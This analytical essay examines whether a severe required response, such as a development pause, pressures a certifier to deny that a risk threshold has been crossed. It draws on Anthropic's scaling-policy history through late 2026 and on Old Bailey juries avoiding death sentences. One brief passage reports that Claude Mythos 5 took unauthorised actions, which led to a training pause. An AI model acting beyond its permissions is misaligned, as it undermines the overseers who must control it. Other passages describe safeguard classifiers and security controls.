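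The safeguards took substantial computing power and staff time. Anthropic installed classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers and block help with weapons. It also adopted more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are such a large file, a thief copying them would probably set off an alarm. The classifiers added "moderate compute overhead" and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Karnofsky recalls that the work drew in many departments with other priorities, and that staff had to deal with customers who complained or wanted exemptions. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. In 2026, Anthropic judged that it had managed the safeguards "at reasonable costs".

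The evidence never became much clearer. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that an amateur could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More than nine months after the launch, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

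Anthropic thus applied the ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that the model had the ability. Preparation made this easier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), work on the safeguards began before any model required them, so much of the money and effort had already been spent by the time of the decision. The company could also remove the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold. Applying them also seems to have done little to commit Anthropic to the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. The policy required it to assess whether the model needed those too, but Anthropic was able to rule this out.

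Anthropic also made the response somewhat lighter. Version 2.2, which took effect in the same month, narrowed the group of attackers against whom ASL-3 security had to protect. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded any employee with sophisticated access and anyone working secretly for a state. Anthropic explained that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, so theft by a handful of employees would add little. That may be correct, but Karnofsky has since written that some staff thought ASL-3 required protection even from skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Because Anthropic could adjust what the trigger required, it had less reason to dispute the trigger.

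### Safeguards that it could not

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. If they did, the company would have to protect its model weights against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

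To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic's stated minimum for AI R&D-5 was the old ASL-4 security standard, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, one level below SL5. Anthropic had written that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4, so SL5 had some relevance, but the minimum could have been achievable even if SL5 was not.

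Karnofsky had advised on the policy before he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He writes that finding that a model had crossed either threshold "could be extremely damaging to the company", because Anthropic would then pause or slow down unilaterally, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the planned safeguards would be strong enough. But he does not think the company "actually made unreasonable calls".

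Karnofsky's account is unusually direct evidence for the severity argument, because he took part in the assessments and names the burden of the response as the source of the pressure. He did have a position to defend, since he had been urging the company to change the policy since February 2025, and one of his main reasons was his claim that the old version distorted its judgment. However, most employers would not want such an admission published. His assurance that the calls were reasonable is harder to assess, because he was close to the decisions and outsiders have seen only part of the evidence behind them. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

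Karnofsky describes pressure to deny a trigger, but nobody has shown that Anthropic gave in to it. Its models may have been below the higher thresholds. That possibility also weakens the comparison with May 2025. CBRN-3, the threshold at issue then, concerns help for amateurs, and the models were already passing most of the quick tests for it. The company may have had better grounds for denying that its models had reached CBRN-4, which concerns help for expert teams. Both cases had the same certifier, and the required responses differed greatly in severity, but the strength of the evidence probably differed as well.

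It is uncertain how much a pause hurts a company. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Investors evidently don't always punish a pause, but they might react differently to one that the company could not end until it met a standard it thought unreachable.

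### Ambiguity and cost

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons for abandoning the old structure. The evidence on whether models had crossed the thresholds was ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the requirements at the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone. Anthropic could have kept the structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

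The pressure that Karnofsky describes depended on both ambiguous evidence and how much the company stood to lose by being cautious. The evidence on CBRN-3 was also ambiguous, yet the company chose caution. At the higher thresholds, it had more to lose by doing so. Those potential losses would have had less effect if the evidence had been clear. If a test had shown beyond argument that a model could do the work of a state weapons laboratory, the company would have found it very difficult to declare otherwise, however much it stood to lose.

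The rule that doubt counts as a trigger made the combination worse. The rule is reasonable when the response is a set of filters. For at least nine months, it was unclear whether Anthropic's models had reached CBRN-3, and the company kept selling them throughout. A similar period of doubt at CBRN-4 could have meant a pause of nine months or more, without anyone having shown that the model was dangerous. A precautionary trigger suits a mild response much better than a severe one, but the RSP used the same kind of trigger for both.

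The political climate affected how much good a pause would do. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Karnofsky came to think that pausing on ambiguous evidence would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

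In the earlier example, a pause that cost $10 billion and would avert a $100 billion loss was worth ordering once the probability of danger passed 10%. If competitors carry on with equally dangerous models, one company's pause might avert only $10 billion of that loss. The required probability would then rise to 100%, so even a certifier with no stake in the company would never order the pause. These figures are invented. A pause that persuaded competitors to stop would be worth far more.

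Apart from the escape clause, the old policy gave staff no way to object that a unilateral pause would be useless or harmful, so anyone who thought so had a motive to conclude that a model was below the threshold.

Version 3.0 addresses this by largely separating the finding from the response. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. A grave assessment does not automatically require a pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, and the severity argument gives some reason to agree with him, but an honest finding now also obliges Anthropic to do much less.

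A conditional version of the pause remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development or release as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. By the logic of the severity argument, the company now has a reason to see its competitors as close behind and careless. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

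### The case against dropping the pause

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but object that Anthropic had let people rely on it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, gathers much of the evidence. When someone complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence about the commitment to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

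The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh added that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety and, he thought, to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to stricter regulation. If he is right, other people may have lost the benefit of that regulation because of Anthropic's promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed some of the details but conceded the main point. He wrote that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than he now thought sensible, and that this deserved criticism.

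The company's defenders can point to the 2023 announcement's warning about rapid revision. Hubinger says in his defence that he claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. But the first version reserved any "substantial loosening" for an extreme emergency, so a reader could fairly conclude that ordinary competition would not justify it. No court would enforce a promise of this kind, so it depends, as thezvi argues, on people being angry when a company breaks it, and their objections are the only penalty.

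Another objection is that Anthropic could have kept the pause and had someone outside the company make the finding, if staff felt pressure because the finding would hurt their own company. Williams and Freund make a similar point when they complain that the company will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic believes the best system for the industry would probably have third parties judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate. Yet version 3.0 guarantees an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, and even then the reviewer only comments on the report and does not make the decision.

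Karnofsky's reply is mostly practical. He argues that a reviewer who made unreasonable public judgments about confidential evidence would be hard to answer, and that suitable reviewers are scarce because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become major donors to them. He says the company is already trying out external reviews and wants to make them regular.

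An outside certifier would have taken the decision away from people whose employer stood to lose, but Anthropic would still have supplied most of the evidence and had just as much reason to dispute it. The certifier also could not have stopped the company from abandoning a voluntary policy after an unwelcome finding. But the company would have had to abandon it publicly, whereas a mistaken finding that a model is below a threshold may go unnoticed.

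Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 rather negatively at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt Anthropic would achieve the same effect by calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried in remarks quoted by thezvi that if there were no fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

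Williams and Freund accepted the change partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it will not honour, and they value the new reports. Whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond. If they were right about the pause, the old commitment put pressure on the company's findings even though the company would probably never have paused.

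## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, February to December 2026

Karnofsky expected honesty to become easier once a serious finding no longer forced Anthropic to pause. On November 10, 2026, less than nine months after the policy changed, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the old policy, meeting the equivalent threshold, AI R&D-5, might have stopped development for years. Because the same company was judging the same kind of ability but faced a far milder response, the declaration is some evidence that a milder response makes a trigger easier to declare. But in those months Anthropic's models also improved, outside reviewers began to check its findings, the threshold's definition changed twice, and the company prepared to go public.

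### The wording of the threshold

The threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples, but for now it assesses only AI research.

Version 3.0 of the policy had a threshold for automated research in February. Anthropic rewrote the test for crossing it five weeks later, in version 3.1. In the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes that revision as mostly clarification but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this test. The changelog does not quote the old wording.

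Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that the company's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research. For an acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

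Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

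Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, made the test for acceleration stricter in two respects.

| | Version 3.1 (April 2) | Version 3.4 (July 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Pace required | Double the baseline | Double the baseline |
| Baseline | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without such help |
| Part played by AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | Plausibly a substantial cause |
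| If the trend continues | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration | It "seems likely to" do so |

The second baseline matters if research is getting harder. For example, AI might once have advanced by 10 units a year, while researchers today would manage only 5 without AI tools and still manage 10 with them. Progress is then twice what it would be without AI, which meets version 3.1's requirement on pace, but it is no faster than before. Version 3.4 would require 20 units a year. Anthropic reasons that if AI tools merely offset a slowdown, the trend may well continue at the same pace. The company wants the threshold to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI models speed up the development of better models, which speed up development further.

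That is a sensible reason, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross, and five weeks later Anthropic reported that it had not crossed it. A company trying to avoid a finding that it had crossed the threshold could have made the same change. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What a crossing requires

Both versions list the same plans for a company that crosses the threshold. Anthropic will run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats from staff or AI systems. It will test its models' alignment systematically and try to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. It will also publish Risk Reports on all this work, which at least one disinterested outside expert will review.

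These plans are not trivial, but according to a footnote, the list summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and adds none. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". The policy also contains much more demanding measures, such as security roughly at RAND's SL4 standard and controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing a model. Anthropic recommends these for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to them unilaterally.

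The firmer duties depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full report and has 30 days to comment. The conditional pause also applies only to developers of highly capable models, and only when competitors are far behind or have contained the risk, so declaring the threshold met doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop anything.

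The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final determination. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

### The February and August risk reports

In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research in any field. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this argument. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept that finding, even though METR expected Anthropic to revise the text.

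Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

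METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. A certifier can reach the right answer on poor evidence, and here an error would have mattered little. But with a faster model, the same survey would have been a weak basis for denying that the company had crossed the threshold.

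On August 14, Anthropic published its second report, which covered February to July. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer show how much further the models had to go.

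By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the pace. Claude could write most of the code without doubling the pace of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only so far when other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding would only double output. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

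The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic's August report several times concedes a version of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Fewer employees could now check the reasoning against the full evidence, because version 3.4 of the policy required Anthropic to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular-clearance staff as before. Anthropic said some material was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

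### METR's two assessments of November 5

METR read the unredacted August report and published its review of the section on automated research on November 5. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a human and a bot on its byline, Anthropic had reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated from the private report's figures that the factor was 1.97.

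METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The threshold was 2 and the estimate was 1.97, so small choices about the data or the baseline could have changed the answer. Anthropic also attributed the faster progress of 2025 mainly to causes other than AI, while accepting that AI had become a key factor in keeping up the pace. A dispute over that attribution could change the finding even if everyone accepted the 1.97 estimate.

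METR published a broader study the same day, listed on its website as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed much of the speedup came from AI's help with the research.

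The figure is similar to the one in the policy but measures something narrower. Anthropic's threshold covers capabilities as a whole, including work that is hard to specify or score, and its baseline is progress without significant help from AI. A doubling on well-specified tasks makes it more likely that the threshold has been crossed, but does not prove it.

Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted material that it said could help other developers go faster, including forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic has a real commercial interest in secrecy, since a full account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to any competitor. But this also means that Anthropic decides which evidence the public can use to question its own finding.

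### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic published three versions of its position in about two weeks while preparing to list its shares. In its October 26 prospectus, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". In a November 2 amendment, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the amendment also included quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power.

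On November 9 Anthropic published a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

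The two statements are compatible because they concern different ways of crossing the threshold. The first way is for a model to replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and the system card covers one model, Mythos 5.2, which did not seem close to doing so. The filing concerns the second way, the pace of progress from model to model, and here the policy lets Anthropic count the progress it expects as well as the progress it observes. A company can reasonably expect its next few models to arrive at double speed even if its latest one does not yet show the doubling.

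Zinner gives a good reason for allowing forecasts. Much of the evidence lags, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in test scores. But a forecast is harder to check, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

The distinction between the model and the trend also affects which responses apply. Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and it had just concluded that its newest model had not. The conditional pause can apply earlier, when Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, but it would still depend on how close and how careful competitors were. Anthropic certified the trigger before working out its response, writing in the filing that it was still "evaluating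 the implications" of meeting the threshold.

On November 12, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was the August report. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and its shares began trading two days later.

### The pauses in training and release

On November 30 newspapers reported that Anthropic was pausing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason other than the threshold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of his essay in which he writes that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models, and had therefore delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He adds that no incident,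 or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He does not mention the threshold in that passage.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei does not say in that passage that Anthropic had stopped the later stages, in which developers refine the model. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and computing power to refine them. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham pause announced so publicly. Neither had inside information, but the first reader's question shows why outsiders can't easily tell how much a pause slows a company's work.

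The pause in release is a separate measure, which Eadicicco describes as covering the general release of new advanced models. It does not withdraw the models that customers already use, and it does not clearly rule out supplying a new model to selected partners, as Anthropic had done before. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing launches among the company's voluntary safety practices. A short pause may have cost Anthropic little in immediate sales, since it had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

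In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. The measures it did take were still burdensome. Amodei points out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up much of a lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, as Nolan reported, and it said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

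Under a smaller measure, the one most closely related to the threshold, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei suggests a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for the whole industry. Anthropic itself decides whether a model advances the frontier, but a 14-day delay gives it little reason to dispute that one does.

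Anthropic had already paused some training in the summer, though no rule required it to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work.

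Anthropic was evidently willing to pause when it could choose the length and the conditions for ending the pause. Under the old policy, it could have resumed only after meeting a security standard that Karnofsky thought might take years to reach. The summer pause also followed specific incidents, so the company did not have to justify it with a forecast or an uncertain rate of progress.

### How much the milder response explains

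By November 10 Anthropic had promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power and was nine days from selling shares. If the old rule had still applied, telling investors that it might have to stop development for years could have ruined the sale. The company would have had a strong incentive to conclude that 1.97 fell short of the threshold of 2, or that its forecasts were too uncertain to count. Under the new rule it could declare the threshold met and continue to evaluate the implications.

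But Anthropic had adopted the milder response in February, and in August it still reported that it had not crossed the threshold. The severity of the response hardly changed between August and November, so it cannot by itself explain why Anthropic's finding changed. At most, the milder response explains why Anthropic felt free to find that it had crossed the threshold once something else had led it toward that conclusion.

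That push may have come from better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Most of the researchers who had considered the question doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, and METR estimated a doubling on well-specified tasks in October. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic crossed the threshold in the autumn and reported it promptly. In that case, an honest certifier would have reached the same finding under the old policy, but we don't know whether Anthropic would have been honest under that much pressure.

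Outside review also made denial less likely to work. Once METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, another report that the company was comfortably below the threshold would have been hard to defend. In the earlier inequality, this means a dispute would have done less to lower the chance of certification. Three days before METR published, Anthropic wrote for the first time that it might imminently meet the threshold, but METR had been working with Anthropic's internal data and the company probably had a good idea of the conclusions.

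Securities law also gave Anthropic reason to disclose a threshold crossing that it believed had occurred, because a company that omits an important fact from its prospectus can be liable to the people who buy its shares. Lawyers tend to favour warning investors even about uncertain risks, since leaving a warning out is usually riskier than including one unnecessarily. The successive drafts of the warning fit this explanation well, as does the fact that Anthropic disclosed the finding in a prospectus without announcing it separately as a safety matter.

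Some investors may even have welcomed the news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the October prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails. A finding that AI has begun to double the pace of research suggests that the plan is working. Under the old policy, the losses from a pause would have far outweighed this advantage. When the required response is mild, smaller considerations such as legal caution and commercial pride can decide whether a company declares a trigger, and most of them favoured a declaration here.

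The changes in the definition do less to explain the finding. The July revision made the threshold harder to cross, so Anthropic reached its finding in spite of it. The permission to rely on expectations did help, but Anthropic had had it since version 3.1 in April and did not use it to declare a crossing in August. The episode is therefore consistent with the severity argument but supports it only modestly. It is better evidence that a mild response allows a company to declare a crossing than that it causes the company to do so.

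Amodei now wants legislation that would restore a severe response for every developer. ABC News quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run mandatory tests. Such a law would remove Anthropic's objection that a pause hands the lead to less careful competitors. Outside testers would also have less to lose from a finding than the company does. But developers would still have billions of dollars at stake, and each would have reason to dispute tests of its own models and defend tests that stopped a competitor.

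## English juries and the death penalty, 1772 to 1871

Independent testers who lose nothing from a finding may still hesitate to make it if it would be disastrous for someone else. Jurors at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, were in this position. They decided whether the accused had committed the crime, and if they convicted someone of a capital offence, the judge generally had to pronounce a death sentence. The conviction corresponds to the certification of an AI trigger, and the death sentence to the mandated response.

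In the nineteenth century Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, but juries still had to decide the same question of guilt. Comparing verdicts before and after each change gives causal evidence of how the severity of a penalty affects a jury's finding. The two episodes at Anthropic could not provide this evidence because they involved a single company and several things changed at once.

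### The trials and the two experiments

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied Old Bailey trials from 1772 to 1871. A court reporter published an account of each session, and historians have digitised more than 200,000 of these trials, including the charge, the verdict, the sentence and some details about the defendant. In an interview on the podcast Probable Causation (*Episode 31*, 2020), Hjalmarsson says that there were more than 200 capital offences by the early 1800s. Trials then lasted about eight minutes on average, and the same jurors sat for one to three weeks, so they had many chances to learn which verdicts led to a death sentence.

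The first of the study's two natural experiments is the abolition of the death penalty. Parliament ended it for shoplifting in 1820, animal theft in 1832, housebreaking in 1833, burglary in 1837 and rape in 1841. Murder remained a capital offence throughout, and manslaughter was never one. At first the usual replacement was transportation to a penal colony in Australia.

Bindler and Hjalmarsson used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in conviction rates for offences that lost the death penalty with the change for offences whose penalty stayed the same. The comparison is needed because London also acquired a professional police force, defence lawyers and a presumption of innocence in this period, and these could have changed conviction rates too. In an invented example, the conviction rate for burglary rises from 60% to 72% when the death penalty ends, while the rate for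 offences with an unchanged penalty rises from 60% to 64%. The researchers would attribute 4 points of the burglary rise to other causes and the remaining 8 to the milder penalty. This is valid only if both rates would have changed by the same amount had the penalty for burglary stayed the same.

The second experiment came from the American Revolution. Before the war, about 75% of sentences were to transportation to America. In 1776 the share fell to zero, and judges sent convicts to prisons or to the hulks of old ships on the Thames instead. Transportation resumed in 1787, to Australia. The interruption, which nobody in the courts had planned, made the expected sentence for non-capital crimes milder. But almost every offence was punishable by transportation, so there was no good comparison group, and the war may have affected verdicts in other ways.

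### How much verdicts changed

Bindler and Hjalmarsson's main estimates for the death penalty cover about 105,000 cases from 1803 to 1871. They dated each reform from the first year without a death sentence for that offence, so they may have misclassified some cases as before or after the reform. Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, reanalysed the data using only five offences that all ceased to be capital in 1832. The table gives the change after abolition, in percentage points.

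| Jury's decision | Bindler and Hjalmarsson | Denteh and Kédagni |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | +7.6 | +6.6 (could be chance) |
| Guilty of the original charge | +15.9 | +16.6 |
| Guilty only of a lesser offence, among those convicted | −15.3 | −15.4 (weak evidence) |
| Recommended for mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 | −5.0 |

Roughly half of the rise in convictions on the original charge came from defendants who would otherwise have gone free, and half from defendants whom juries would otherwise have convicted of a lesser offence. The rise in convictions on the original charge passes all of Bindler and Hjalmarsson's statistical tests, but the evidence that fewer defendants went free is weaker. With only 25 groups of offences to compare, their strictest test gives about an 11% chance of seeing so large a change in convictions on any charge if abolition had no effect. Denteh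 and Kédagni estimate that errors in dating the reforms probably made the measured effects slightly too small.

The effect depended on the crime. For violent and sexual offences, convictions on any charge rose by 37%, or about 22 percentage points according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). For property crimes, convictions on any charge hardly changed, but convictions on the original charge rose by 21%. Hjalmarsson's explanation is that a jury could usually convict a thief of a smaller theft, whereas most violent crimes had no lesser version, so a jury that wanted to spare the defendant had to acquit.

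Women benefited more than men from juries' reluctance to convict. When the death penalty ended, conviction rates for violent crime rose by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men. *The Persistence of the Criminal Justice Gender Gap* (2020), by the same two economists, suggests that an all-male judiciary had protected women from the harshest punishments.

The halt in transportation had a smaller effect, making juries about 5 percentage points more likely to convict in non-capital cases. When transportation resumed, convictions fell again, but by too little to rule out chance. French juries may have reacted similarly. From 1832 they could find mitigating circumstances, which reduced the sentence. The nineteenth-century mathematician Poisson credited this change with raising the conviction rate from 54% to 59%, although he too had no comparison group (*English Translation of Poisson's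 "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"*, 2019).

### Did the mix of cases change?

Abolition might have changed which cases came to court. Many victims did not want to see a thief hang for a minor theft. In March 1811, an MP named Abercromby told the Commons that magistrates had committed 669 people for trial between 1802 and 1806 under the law on stealing from houses, but that only 379 had stood trial (Hansard). He blamed victims' reluctance to prosecute. If the milder penalty brought stronger cases to court, convictions would have risen even if jurors had behaved as before.

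Bindler and Hjalmarsson found no clear jump in the number of cases when an offence ceased to be capital. As a rough measure of how strong the cases were, they also searched the trial reports for words such as "evidence", "witness" and "police", which became, if anything, slightly less common after the reforms. In a sample of 301 passages containing the word "evidence", 80% referred to the presence of evidence and 15% to its absence, so the word is a reasonable if crude guide. Conviction rates had moved in parallel before the reforms, and leaving out any one offence made little difference to the results.

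Some of the measured effect may come from witnesses. In 1811, one opponent of reform complained that witnesses as well as juries deliberately ignored the value of stolen goods. If witnesses later became franker, a word count would not detect the change.

The results may also overstate the effect on a typical offence. Hjalmarsson sees no sign that people knew which offence Parliament would reform next, except for forgery, but reformers used juries' behaviour as an argument for repeal. Parliament may therefore have acted first where the death penalty distorted verdicts most.

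### Thirty-nine shillings

Theft from a house was capital only if the goods were worth at least a set sum, which was 40 shillings (£2) in 1811 and £5 by 1829. The jury decided their value. In January 1829 a widow named Mary Rice was tried for stealing a watch and other items worth £9. According to The Spectator's *Old Bailey Sessions*, the judge, Sir James Alan Park, remarked that people often accused juries of undervaluing goods "from humane motives", but told the jurors that he did not see how they could do so in this case. They convicted her of stealing goods worth £4 19s, one shilling below the capital threshold. The judge shook his head, and Rice was sentenced to seven years' transportation.

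The jurors could have honestly doubted the value of a watch, which has no exact price, but not the value of a banknote. Abercromby told the Commons of a woman who had stolen a £10 note and whose jury valued it at less than 40 shillings. Hansard records that in April 1811 Samuel Whitbread described a thief who took six £10 notes and whose jury convicted him of stealing 39 shillings. Another jury acquitted a defendant of stealing money by supposing that all of it might be counterfeit.

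Such verdicts were probably common. Abercromby counted 895 trials and 740 convictions over ten years. In 414 of the convictions, or 56%, the jury valued the stolen goods at less than 40 shillings. Some of the goods must really have been worth that little, but he thought a great many were worth more. Juries also adjusted their valuations to the legal limit, choosing 39 shillings when it was 40 and £4 19s when it was £5.

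Nobody corrected the juries, and courts eventually accepted the practice. In *State v. Bennet* (1815), the Supreme Court of South Carolina had to decide whether a jury could value goods at less than twelve pence when every witness swore they were worth much more. Judge Nott conceded that this might look absurd, but let the verdict stand because the custom, which the English jurist William Blackstone had called "pious perjury", was too old to question.

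The opponent who had complained about witnesses offered to raise the value at which theft from a house became a capital crime, from 40 shillings to £40. This would have removed most of the pressure on juries without abolishing the death penalty for the offence. The Commons voted for repeal instead, by 50 to 39, but the Lords rejected it.

### More proof, or mercy?

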